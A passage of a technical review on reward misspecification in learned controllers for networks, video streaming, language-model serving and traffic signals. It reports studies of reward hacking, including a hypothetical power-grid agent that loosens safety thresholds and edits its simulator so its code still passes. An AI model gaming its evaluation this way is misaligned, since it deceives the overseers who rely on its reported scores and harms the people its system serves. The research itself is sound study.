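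| Senders | Slowest rate as share of fastest, learned | Slowest rate as share of fastest, DCQCN | Queueing delay, learned | Queueing delay, DCQCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95% | 56% | 8 µs | 11 µs |
| 1,024 | 70% | 50% | 15 µs | 13 µs |
| 4,096 | 44% | 65% | 26 µs | 12 µs |
| 8,192 | 29% | 64% | 42 µs | 12 µs |

The reward's equilibrium is fair for any number of senders, but the trained controller moved further from it as the number grew. At 4,096 senders and above, DCQCN was fairer than the learned controller, had less delay and used slightly more of the switch's capacity. In another test, short transfers interrupted a long one. The learned controller quickly returned to full speed afterwards, whereas DCQCN did not recover within a reasonable time. Tessler and colleagues also ran the learned controller on real hardware, but their table of those results includes only the switch's utilisation,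 not delay or fairness.

The proof of equal shares assumes that all senders see the same relative increase in round-trip time. This is reasonable in a datacentre, where waiting in a congested switch takes far longer than crossing the empty network. On the Internet, a 20 ms queue doubles a 20 ms round trip but lengthens a 200 ms one by 10 per cent. To reach the same target, the sender on the longer path would have to send at about 3.3 times the other's rate ((2 ÷ 1.1)²).

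### Penalising queues at the switches

A central controller can use measurements from the switches instead of relying on each sender to infer what is happening there. Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Iroko*, built an emulator for testing this approach in datacentres. The controller sees the switches' queues, link use and active transfers, then sets a maximum rate for each computer. Its reward adds up the bandwidth in use and subtracts two penalties:

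- The queue penalty is the square of the fraction of the buffer in use, multiplied by the number of network interfaces.
- The fairness penalty is the standard deviation of the rates that the controller allocates.

Because the penalty squares the queue length, a queue that fills a tenth of the buffer incurs a hundredth of the penalty for a full one. The penalty also counts a queue regardless of whose packets caused it, so the controller cannot increase its reward by moving delay from one computer to another. Iroko had a fairness penalty six years before Astraea, although its central controller would be impractical on the Internet, where no single operator controls all the senders and switches.

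In the simplest experiment by Ruffy and colleagues, two computers each tried to send 10 Mbps across a shared 10 Mbps link, so a fair split was 5 Mbps each. All three learning algorithms tested earned more reward than TCP New Vegas, a delay-based algorithm, and kept the queue shorter. None beat DCTCP, a hand-written datacentre algorithm that slows down when switches mark packets to warn of a growing queue. The results are preliminary because the researchers did little tuning and the learned controllers acted only once every half second.

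In a larger network with 16 computers and 20 switches, the learning algorithm with the best overall performance settled on a very low bandwidth. Ruffy and colleagues thought that more training and tuning were needed before drawing conclusions, but the reward may also have contributed. Each computer's bandwidth can add at most one point to the reward, while the weight on queues grows with the number of interfaces. In a large network, a controller can therefore avoid heavy penalties by keeping the queues empty and leaving much of the capacity unused.

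## Why stronger optimisation can make an omission worse

Training a controller for longer, or giving it a larger neural network, usually raises its reward. Users benefit too if the omitted objectives stay roughly the same. But a controller may get its last few points of reward by making those objectives much worse. A theorem about shared resources describes when this happens, and a queue is simple enough that we can check each of the theorem's assumptions.

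### Attributes that compete for a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is always better. Their model works as follows:

- The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which combinations of attributes s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another.
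- Attribute i cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ.
- The proxy covers only J of the L attributes, and the optimiser eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

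Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable. They therefore prove a separate theorem, which shows that optimisation is sure to push utility below a chosen level u if two conditions both hold. First, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set). Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and how low depends on u.

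Their example is a feed that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy covers only revenue and quality. Suppose that the floors are zero and that the feed starts with high diversity and well-being:

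| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the optimiser improves the feed because a small loss of diversity and well-being brings a large gain in revenue and quality. Past the middle row, each further step loses more than it gains. The proxy keeps rising, so it does not show that the feed is getting worse.

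### The buffer sets the floor

On a network link, the attributes are throughput, low loss and low queueing delay. A reward for throughput and low loss omits queueing delay, which at worst is the delay of a full buffer.

Buffer size also determines how closely loss follows delay. A penalty for loss affects the sender only once the queue overflows. If a sender exceeds the capacity of a 100 Mbps link by 1 Mbps, that can take anything from a fraction of a second to a minute:

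| Buffer | Longest queueing delay at 100 Mbps | Time until a 1 Mbps surplus causes loss | Longest queueing delay at 10 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 KB | 0.6 ms | 0.06 s | 6 ms |
| 37.5 KB | 3 ms | 0.3 s | 30 ms |
| 750 KB | 60 ms | 6 s | 600 ms |
| 7.5 MB | 600 ms | 60 s | 6 s |

A 7.5 KB buffer holds only five packets and, when full, adds 0.6 ms of delay at 100 Mbps, which nobody on a call notices. Penalising loss is enough here, because the sender sees losses within a few round trips of exceeding the link's capacity. It is not enough with a 750 KB buffer, which Vivace filled when it ran without a delay term.

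A designer can turn this into a quick check. If the most sensitive user of a link can accept 20 ms of queueing delay, omitting delay can push the queue past that limit only if the buffer is larger than 250 KB at 100 Mbps, or 25 KB at 10 Mbps. But the sender's designer rarely knows the buffer size or speed of every link the sender will use.

The theorem about floors also assumes that extra delay improves something the proxy rewards, which is another assumption a link may not satisfy. When a single sender uses a link with constant capacity, extra delay improves nothing the proxy rewards, so a perfect optimiser would have no reason to fill or empty the queue. Allegro filled it anyway because its software briefly counted surplus packets in the queue as extra throughput.

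A sender does gain throughput by adding delay when it competes with other senders. In a shared first-in, first-out queue, senders with equal base round-trip times divide the link in proportion to their data in flight. Suppose two senders on the 100 Mbps link each have 375 KB in flight. The queue holds 375 KB, the round-trip time is 60 ms and each sender gets 50 Mbps. If one of them doubles its data in flight, the 750 KB buffer fills, the round-trip time rises to 90 ms and that sender gets 67 Mbps. This is the trade-off in the proof. Only the buffer size limits it, so with a larger buffer the sender could gain still more throughput by adding more delay.

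Changing capacity also makes a queue useful, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, a queue of 187.5 KB kept the link busy when its capacity jumped from 100 to 150 Mbps. If capacity never jumps by more than that, a longer queue adds no throughput and makes overflow more likely. A perfect optimiser penalised for loss would then keep about 15 ms of queue at 100 Mbps, even in a buffer that could hold 60 ms.

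### Nine proxies and increasingly capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens to the real objective as agents get better at pursuing a flawed one. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments and scored them on a separate "true" reward, which stood for what the designer wanted. They divided the flaws into three kinds:

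- **Misweighting:** the proxy covers the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time, such as congestion on highways but not on local streets.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
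|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Road traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No |
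| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

A reward that omits delay is most like the COVID proxy that leaves out political cost. A sender that measures delay only on its own packets has a scope problem, because it misses the delay it causes for everyone else.

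The clearest case is a simulated highway merge, where cars on a ramp have to join the main road. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The trained policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. For each one, it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars.

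Policies with small neural networks let the autonomous cars merge, which slowed the traffic on the main road slightly. Policies with larger networks got a higher reward by stopping the autonomous cars on the ramp, so that the cars on the main road never had to slow down. Cars on the main road greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

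Average speed fails as a proxy here because a stopped car can lower it only so far, while that car's commute keeps getting longer as it waits. Suppose 20 cars on the main road and one on the ramp each have 1 km to go. If the ramp car merges, it travels at 15 metres per second and the others travel at 20. If it waits, the others travel at 25 metres per second, but the ramp car takes ten minutes to arrive.

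| | Average speed while the ramp car merges or waits | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 19.8 m/s | 51 s |
| Ramp car waits | 23.8 m/s | 67 s |

In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell sharply at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Such transitions can make small-scale tests misleading. A designer who tried only the smaller networks on the merging task would have seen cars merging normally.

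The experiments also varied kinds of capability other than network size. Giving the traffic policy finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More random COVID testing gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the results for network size had shown no harm from this proxy.

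In the less dramatic cases, whether the outcome is worse depends on whose objective counts as true. For insulin dosing, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. A patient who can afford it might still prefer the lower risk. In the COVID simulation, larger networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions earlier, but this was politically damaging because the public could not yet see a crisis.

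Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward. In the game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

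### A proxy can match the goal until training changes behaviour

Pan and colleagues found that the true reward could fall even when it had a strong positive correlation with the proxy. Among the environments where they measured the correlation, it was negative only in the merge with average speed as the proxy.

The correlation also depends on how agents behave when it is measured. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, revisited the same traffic simulator and found that, with human-like driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. This relationship no longer held once they trained a policy to maximise speed. Throughput could look like an equally good proxy for low delay in a network's records, since uncongested links often have both high throughput and low delay. Those records would not show how delay changes once a sender maximises throughput.

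A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this works. A system can produce three outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest score by a narrow margin. Suppose that the system initially produces them 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the time. Proxy and quality then have a correlation of 0.94. Training multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, with a smaller λ meaning stronger optimisation:

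| Optimisation | Share of worst output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.75 |
| Mild (λ = 0.05) | 3% | 0.87 |
| Strong (λ = 0.005) | 52% | 0.64 |
| Very strong (λ = 0.002) | 99.8% | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces the middle output with the best one. A rare, bad output that earns slightly more reward comes to make up a large share of outputs only under strong optimisation.

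### The geometry of rising and then falling

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this law geometrically for environments with finitely many states and actions. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later occurrences. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies form a polytope in this space, a solid with flat faces and corners.

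Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When training reaches a face, it has to move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward. With each new face, the proxy rises less per step and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

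This leads to an early-stopping rule. The designer picks an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training as soon as

gain in proxy reward ÷ change in frequencies < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

A simplified two-dimensional example shows why this works. One axis is throughput and the other is low delay, scaled so that users value one unit of each equally. A proxy that omits delay points along the throughput axis, while the true reward points halfway between the axes. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is therefore 45 degrees, and its sine is 0.71.

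| Where training is | Throughput gained per step | Low delay lost per step | True reward per step | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link has spare capacity | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | Continue |
| Face where throughput costs some delay | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.14 | Continue |
| Face where throughput costs more delay | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.14 | Stop |

The proxy is throughput alone, so the second column lists its gain per step. The true reward starts to fall when this gain drops below 0.71.

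Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it often stops while the true reward is still rising. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

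The rule also has a weakness when the reward omits an objective. If some users value low delay ten times as much as throughput, the correct angle is 84 degrees, and training should stop as soon as extra throughput adds appreciable delay. A designer who assumed 45 degrees would continue along the face in the table's second row, where every step harms those users. To choose a safe angle, the designer has to know roughly how much delay matters, which is almost enough information to put delay into the reward.

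Laidlaw and colleagues limit optimisation by penalising a policy for moving away from a base policy that already behaves acceptably. They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves, which depends on how well the proxy and the true reward correlate under the base policy. The choice of base policy matters on a network link because a controller that had to stay close to CUBIC could inherit CUBIC's standing queue.

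The true reward can stay flat instead of rising and then falling. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a proxy based on surface features of a legal-reasoning model's answers climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

### Testing newer theory on a link

Wang and Huang (2026) claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. More effort on one quality always improves it, with diminishing returns, and does not affect the others. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent.

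Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them and weights it correctly, and λ is 0.8. The agent then acts as if the covered quality had a weight of 1 and the other 0.2. If each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, an even split is best, but the agent devotes 96 per cent of its effort to the covered quality and 4 per cent to the other. Total quality falls by 17 per cent. This loss is limited, whereas the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is unbounded.

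A congestion controller does not fit this model well because it has no separate budget for delay. Its one decision, how fast to send, affects throughput, loss and delay together. With a 7.5 KB buffer, a sender that tries to avoid loss also keeps delay low, even though its objective omits delay. The model makes under-investment inevitable by assuming that qualities compete for effort and cannot help one another. That assumption suits a sender that can take bandwidth from others by lengthening the queue better than it suits a single sender on a steady link.

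Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more alarming conclusion. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The minimum is

information in bits ≥ D ÷ p

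Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. D measures the gap between the performance the designer requires and the performance an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. If these two performance levels are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. That assumption fails on a link, where a delay of 41 ms is about as good as one of 40 ms. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a version in which large groups of outcomes share the same value and p is the chance of reaching a group. On most wired links, a capable sender can reach the group "busy link, short queue", so p is close to 1 and the minimum drops to a few bits. A low minimum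 does not prove that a short specification is enough, but Vivace's single delay term was nearly enough on the 100 Mbps test link.

The range of possible actions also differs. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent for a power grid whose reward counts outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then changes the simulator so its code still passes. A congestion controller can only choose how fast to send, and the buffer limits how much queueing delay that can cause. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known cases of agents exploiting a reward have been benign, and that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they find it.

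Their result on limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' law, carries over more easily. They show that an agent with a suitable proxy can improve on an uninformed policy if the designer restrains optimisation enough. A partly trained sender that raises its rate from 50 to 95 Mbps on an otherwise idle 100 Mbps link helps its user and delays no one, but it starts to cause harm when it tries to gain the last few megabits per second.

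*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tries to restrain optimisation only where the reward is unreliable, by giving less weight to rewards on which several learned value estimates, or several human annotators, disagree. It reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward exploitation on its benchmarks. But the method depends on disagreement increasing with the error in the reward. If throughput and loss are easy to measure and the reward omits delay, all the estimates can agree on a high value for a full queue.

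### From perfect optimisers to trained controllers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe an optimiser that eventually pushes the proxy to its limit. Training may stop well before that, and the trained controller then runs with a fixed neural network, often on links unlike those it was trained on. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of such fixed systems to future work. A trained controller can be far from optimal even on objectives that its reward includes. Astraea, for example, had poor throughput when network conditions changed every ten seconds.

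A controller can fill a queue without strong optimisation. CUBIC has no reward and does not learn, but its queueing delay averaged 53 ms in the earlier 100 Mbps example, where the buffer could add at most 60 ms. A far more capable controller with the same buffer could raise that average by only 7 ms. It could do more damage by taking bandwidth from other senders, or by quickly filling much larger buffers that a cautious sender would take minutes to fill.

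The best experimental evidence that greater capability makes an omission worse comes from Pan and colleagues' simulations, none of which includes a packet queue. The comparison of Vivace with and without its delay term did not vary capability. A direct test would train congestion controllers of several sizes, with and without a delay term, and measure the queue on links with small buffers and links with large ones. If the link model is right, larger controllers would make little difference to delay with a 7.5 KB buffer, and any sudden change in strategy would appear where senders compete for a large buffer.

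## The same omission in streaming, model serving, traffic and robots

People also train controllers to choose the quality of a video stream, the order in which a server answers requests, the timing of a traffic light and the speed of a drone's motors. In all four cases, researchers have measured harm to something the reward left out. Few of these studies isolate the effect of the omission as clearly as the tests of Vivace with and without its delay term.

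### Video streaming

A streaming service splits a programme into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk at several bitrates (amounts of data per second of video). The viewer's player downloads chunks ahead of time into a playback buffer, and the picture freezes if the buffer empties. An adaptive bitrate controller chooses which version of the next chunk to download.

Pensieve is a neural network that makes this choice. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained it in a simulator with the following reward for a whole video:

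reward = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q turns the bitrate into a quality score, and Tₙ is how many seconds the video stalls while the chunk downloads. The last term penalises changes in quality. In the simplest version, q is the bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so a one-second stall cancels the score of a chunk at the top bitrate of 4.3 Mbps. With this reward and two variants, Pensieve scored 12 to 25 per cent higher on average than the best existing controller.

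The reward has no term for how far a live broadcast lags behind the event. A video player cannot download what has not been filmed yet, so if it holds 15 seconds of live video, it is at least 15 seconds behind. A longer buffer prevents stalls, so anyone using this reward to choose the buffer size would favour a large one. Mao and colleagues allowed up to 60 seconds in their tests. That delay is harmless for a film, but someone watching a live football match might see a goal a minute late.

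The reward has no separate term for start-up delay either. Pensieve's simulator counts a stall whenever a chunk takes longer to download than the buffered video takes to play. This rule penalises a slow start only if the software also applies it to the first chunk. On a 2 Mbps connection, a four-second first chunk takes 0.6 seconds to download at the lowest bitrate and 8.6 seconds at the highest.

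The reward also uses bitrate as a stand-in for the picture quality viewers see. A newsreader at a desk can look good at a bitrate that would blur a football match.

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) tested Pensieve with real viewers on Puffer, a free website that streams live television. They randomly assigned each session to one of five controllers without telling the viewer which one. The main comparison covers 458,801 streams from 2019, or 8.5 years of video. They measured picture quality with SSIM, which compares each compressed chunk with the original.

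| Controller | Picture quality | Time stalled | Average visit | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 16.5 dB | 0.17% | 28.5 min | 0.97 dB |
| BBA | 16.8 dB | 0.19% | 29.6 min | 1.03 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 16.2 dB | 0.10% | 27.4 min | 0.90 dB |
| MPC-HM | 16.8 dB | 0.25% | 27.9 min | 0.72 dB |
| Fugu | 16.9 dB | 0.12% | 32.6 min | 0.68 dB |

BBA is a simple rule that chooses chunks based on how full the buffer is. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.3 dB lower than BBA's, and the difference in stalls was too small to distinguish from chance. On connections slower than 6 Mbps, Pensieve stalled less than BBA, but its picture quality was considerably lower. In the final version of the study, after 38.6 years of video, Yan and colleagues still found simple buffer-based control difficult to beat.

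Pensieve was the only one of the five that did not use SSIM in its objective, because Yan and colleagues could not modify it. They found that controllers which maximised average SSIM delivered better pictures for the same amount of data. But the omission may explain only part of Pensieve's result. RobustMPC-HM maximised SSIM too, yet had the worst pictures, apparently because it was too cautious about the connection's speed. Yan and colleagues mainly blame Pensieve's training in simulation, which did not reproduce the variability of real connections. Retraining Pensieve with SSIM in its reward would better test the effect of the omission.

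Their own correction, Fugu, combines an objective that includes SSIM with a neural network that predicts how long each chunk will take to download. The network learns from Puffer's real traffic. When they trained it on emulated connections instead, with the same objective, Fugu performed terribly for real viewers. Fugu's viewers stayed 10 to 20 per cent longer on average than those of the other controllers, but sessions longer than two and a half hours accounted for the whole difference, and the researchers do not fully understand why.

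The main comparison does not cover start-up time or lag, so it provides no evidence that omitting them from the reward caused harm. Puffer also limited the playback buffer to 15 seconds, which limits how much lag the buffer can cause under any reward.

*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar controller at Facebook. According to Yan and colleagues, it raised the average bitrate by 1.6 per cent, but a trial with 30 million streams detected no change in stalls. The bitrate figure alone does not show whether viewers saw better pictures.

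### Language-model serving

A server that runs a large language model first processes the user's prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). Users experience two delays, the time to first token and the time per output token after that. *DistServe* (2024) explains that the total delay is the time to first token plus the time per output token multiplied by the number of tokens.

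Servers batch requests because part of the work in each step is the same for one request as for fifty. A larger batch produces more tokens per second overall, but each step takes longer, so every user's answer appears more slowly. New prompts compete for the same processors. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) measures this interference as the number of prompt tokens the server processes for each token of a user's answer. If the server processes 50,000 prompt tokens while a user receives 100 tokens, the interference is 500.

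A reward for tokens per second leaves out both delays. Goodput corrects this by counting only the requests per second that meet a target for each delay. Suppose that every answer is 200 tokens long and that the targets are one second to the first token and 45 ms per token after that. A server might perform like this at two batch sizes:

| Batch size | Average time per token | Tokens per second | Requests per second | Share that meets both targets | Goodput |
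|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 ms | 1,000 | 5 | 96% | 4.8 |
| 64 | 40 ms | 1,600 | 8 | 45% | 3.6 |

The larger batch produces 60 per cent more tokens, but goodput falls by a quarter. A request counts towards goodput only if it meets both targets. With the larger batch, 70 per cent of requests might meet the first target and 60 per cent the second, while only 45 per cent meet both.

Leaving out just one of the delays can also lead to the wrong design. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* reports that running prefill and decode on the same processors works best when the delay target for the first token is tight and the target for each later token is relaxed. Running them on separate processors works best in the opposite case.

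Language models now write some of these systems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a language model writes a program, an evaluator runs it on a fixed set of workloads, and the score guides the next version. A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), explains that the evaluator is usually a simulator. The score has the same role as a reward, so a delay that the evaluator does not measure does not affect which programs are kept.

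According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), Google's AlphaEvolve used a simulator to write a rule for the company's Borg scheduler, and Google deployed the rule across its fleet. The survey also warns that automatically written policies can overfit the evaluator, and notes that several studies report reward hacking, where a program scores highly without doing what its designers wanted.

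In *AgentServeSim* (2026), a language model revised scheduling policies for agent workloads, and a simulator scored them on average job completion time. The best new policies reduced that average by 0.5 and 2.8 per cent compared with the hand-written ones they started from. Because the score is an average, it could improve even if the slowest jobs took longer.

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that includes both delays. In it, 11 AI coding models had eight hours to improve a basic server for a particular language model and set of processors. The tests replay recorded sessions of coding assistants, in which many requests have to wait for earlier answers. The score is the total value of the tokens, at fixed prices, from requests that meet both delay targets, divided by the cost of the processors.

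The same tests show what would have happened if the score had omitted delay. The table below gives the value of all tokens and of those that counted, per dollar of processor cost. Some of the figures were calculated from others in the article. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are coding models from Anthropic, and their servers had to run the Qwen models.

| Server | Value of all tokens | Share that met both targets | Score |
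|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5's, for Qwen3.5 9B | 6.42 | 68% | 4.34 |
| Opus 5.5's, for Qwen3.5 9B | 5.56 | 79% | 4.40 |
| Opus 5.5's, for Qwen3.8 27B, in development | 3.93 | 76% | 2.99 |
| The same server in the final test | 2.86 | 17% | 0.48 |

For Qwen3.5 9B, Sonnet's server would have scored 15 per cent higher than Opus's if the score had ignored delay, although about a third of the token value from Sonnet's server came from requests that were too slow. For Qwen3.8 27B, the value of all tokens fell by 27 per cent between development and the final test, but the value of tokens that met the targets fell by 84 per cent, so anyone who monitored only token output would have missed most of the decline.

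In that last run, Opus 5.5 had a good objective but tested it under unusually easy conditions. It raised the number of simultaneous sessions from 10 to 16, but the development test supporting this choice started with a much lighter load than usual. Zhong and colleagues later revealed the problem by checking 128 other random versions of the workload, which took under eight seconds.

Another coding model, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, tightened its server's admission rule to protect the time per output token. Under the new rule, prompts of certain lengths could never start, even after all other requests had finished, and the final test stalled on a 315,000-token prompt. Time per output token covers only requests that have started, so it can look excellent even if one user's request never starts. Zhong and colleagues treat the stall as a gap in testing. The coding model had checked only a short prompt and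 a replay that completed 11 requests.

Goodput also counts a request that is one second late the same as one that is an hour late. Sonnet 5.5's server for Qwen3.8 27B scored 37 per cent above the best existing serving software, but one request in ten waited more than 46 seconds for its first token, compared with 11 seconds for Opus 5.5's best server. Such waits may be tolerable when a coding assistant works unattended, but not when someone is chatting. The targets don't show which waits users would accept, because Zhong and colleagues based them on the delays of existing software.

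### Traffic signals

A simple reward for a traffic-signal controller is the number of vehicles that clear the junction, which leaves out how long each vehicle waits. Suppose a main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every 3 seconds, and a side road carries 60, or one a minute. When a light is green, one queued vehicle clears it every 2 seconds, and each change of lights wastes 5 seconds.

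If the controller plans only 20 seconds ahead, keeping the main road green clears about 6.7 vehicles. Switching leaves 15 seconds of green for the side road, enough for seven vehicles. Switching therefore clears more vehicles only if at least seven are waiting on the side road, and by then the first driver has waited six minutes.

A controller that looks further ahead is rewarded for serving the side road, because this raises the total from 1,200 to 1,260 vehicles an hour. But the hourly total is the same whether the side road gets a green light every 90 seconds or only once an hour, since two minutes of green is enough for all 60 waiting vehicles to leave. With one green an hour, the average side-road driver waits half an hour.

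A penalty on queue length does distinguish between these timings, because every vehicle adds to the penalty for as long as it waits. Letting one side-road vehicle through stops the main road for about 12 seconds. Four vehicles queue up there, and the queue takes another 24 seconds to clear, which adds up to 72 vehicle-seconds of waiting. If the side road gets a green light every T seconds, the average number of waiting vehicles at the junction is roughly

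72/T + T/120

The second term is the side road's own queue. The sum is lowest when T is about 93 seconds, so the average side-road driver waits about 46 seconds.

*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) describes queue length, waiting time and pressure as common parts of a reward. They can favour different vehicles. Suppose one side-road vehicle has waited 300 seconds and three main-road vehicles have waited 5 seconds each:

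| Penalty | Now | After the side-road vehicle leaves | After the three main-road vehicles leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Square of the total queue | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Total time waited so far | 315 | 15 | 300 |

The first two penalties favour the main road at this moment, while the third strongly favours the driver who has waited five minutes. Squaring the total queue discourages long queues but adds no extra penalty when a single vehicle waits a long time.

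Pressure compares the number of vehicles on each approach with the number on the road they are about to enter. It discourages the controller from sending vehicles towards a full road. When the exits are clear, pressure is much like queue length and gives the lone driver no special protection.

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester. For each reward, they trained ten controllers and tested the best one 100 times at each of three levels of demand: 1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles an hour. The highest was slightly more than the junction could serve. The table gives average waiting times in seconds for some of the rewards and for a standard British method that extends a green light while vehicles keep arriving.

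| Reward or method | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles cleared | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Square of the total queue | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Time stopped since the last action | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in time stopped | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Standard method (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

At low demand, the controller rewarded for clearing vehicles produced an average wait more than four times as long as the one penalised for the squared queue length. At medium demand, the wait was about six times as long. The controller rewarded for clearing vehicles also did much worse than the standard method. When the junction has spare capacity, any reasonable signal timing eventually clears the same number of vehicles, so this reward hardly distinguishes good timings from bad ones.

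The published averages do not show whether delays were worst on the side roads. At low demand, though, it seems unlikely that the side roads never got a green light. If a tenth of the traffic had come from side roads that had a red light throughout a 30-minute run, those vehicles alone would have added about 90 seconds to the average wait.

Penalising the time vehicles spent stopped led to longer waits than penalising queues. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that the learning algorithm handles queue lengths and speeds better because these describe the junction at a single moment, whereas stopped time also depends on earlier moments. Their penalty for stopped time also counts only the time since the last action, so it doesn't give extra weight to a driver who has already waited five minutes. A reward can therefore include the right objective and still work worse than one based on a related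 quantity that is easier to learn from.

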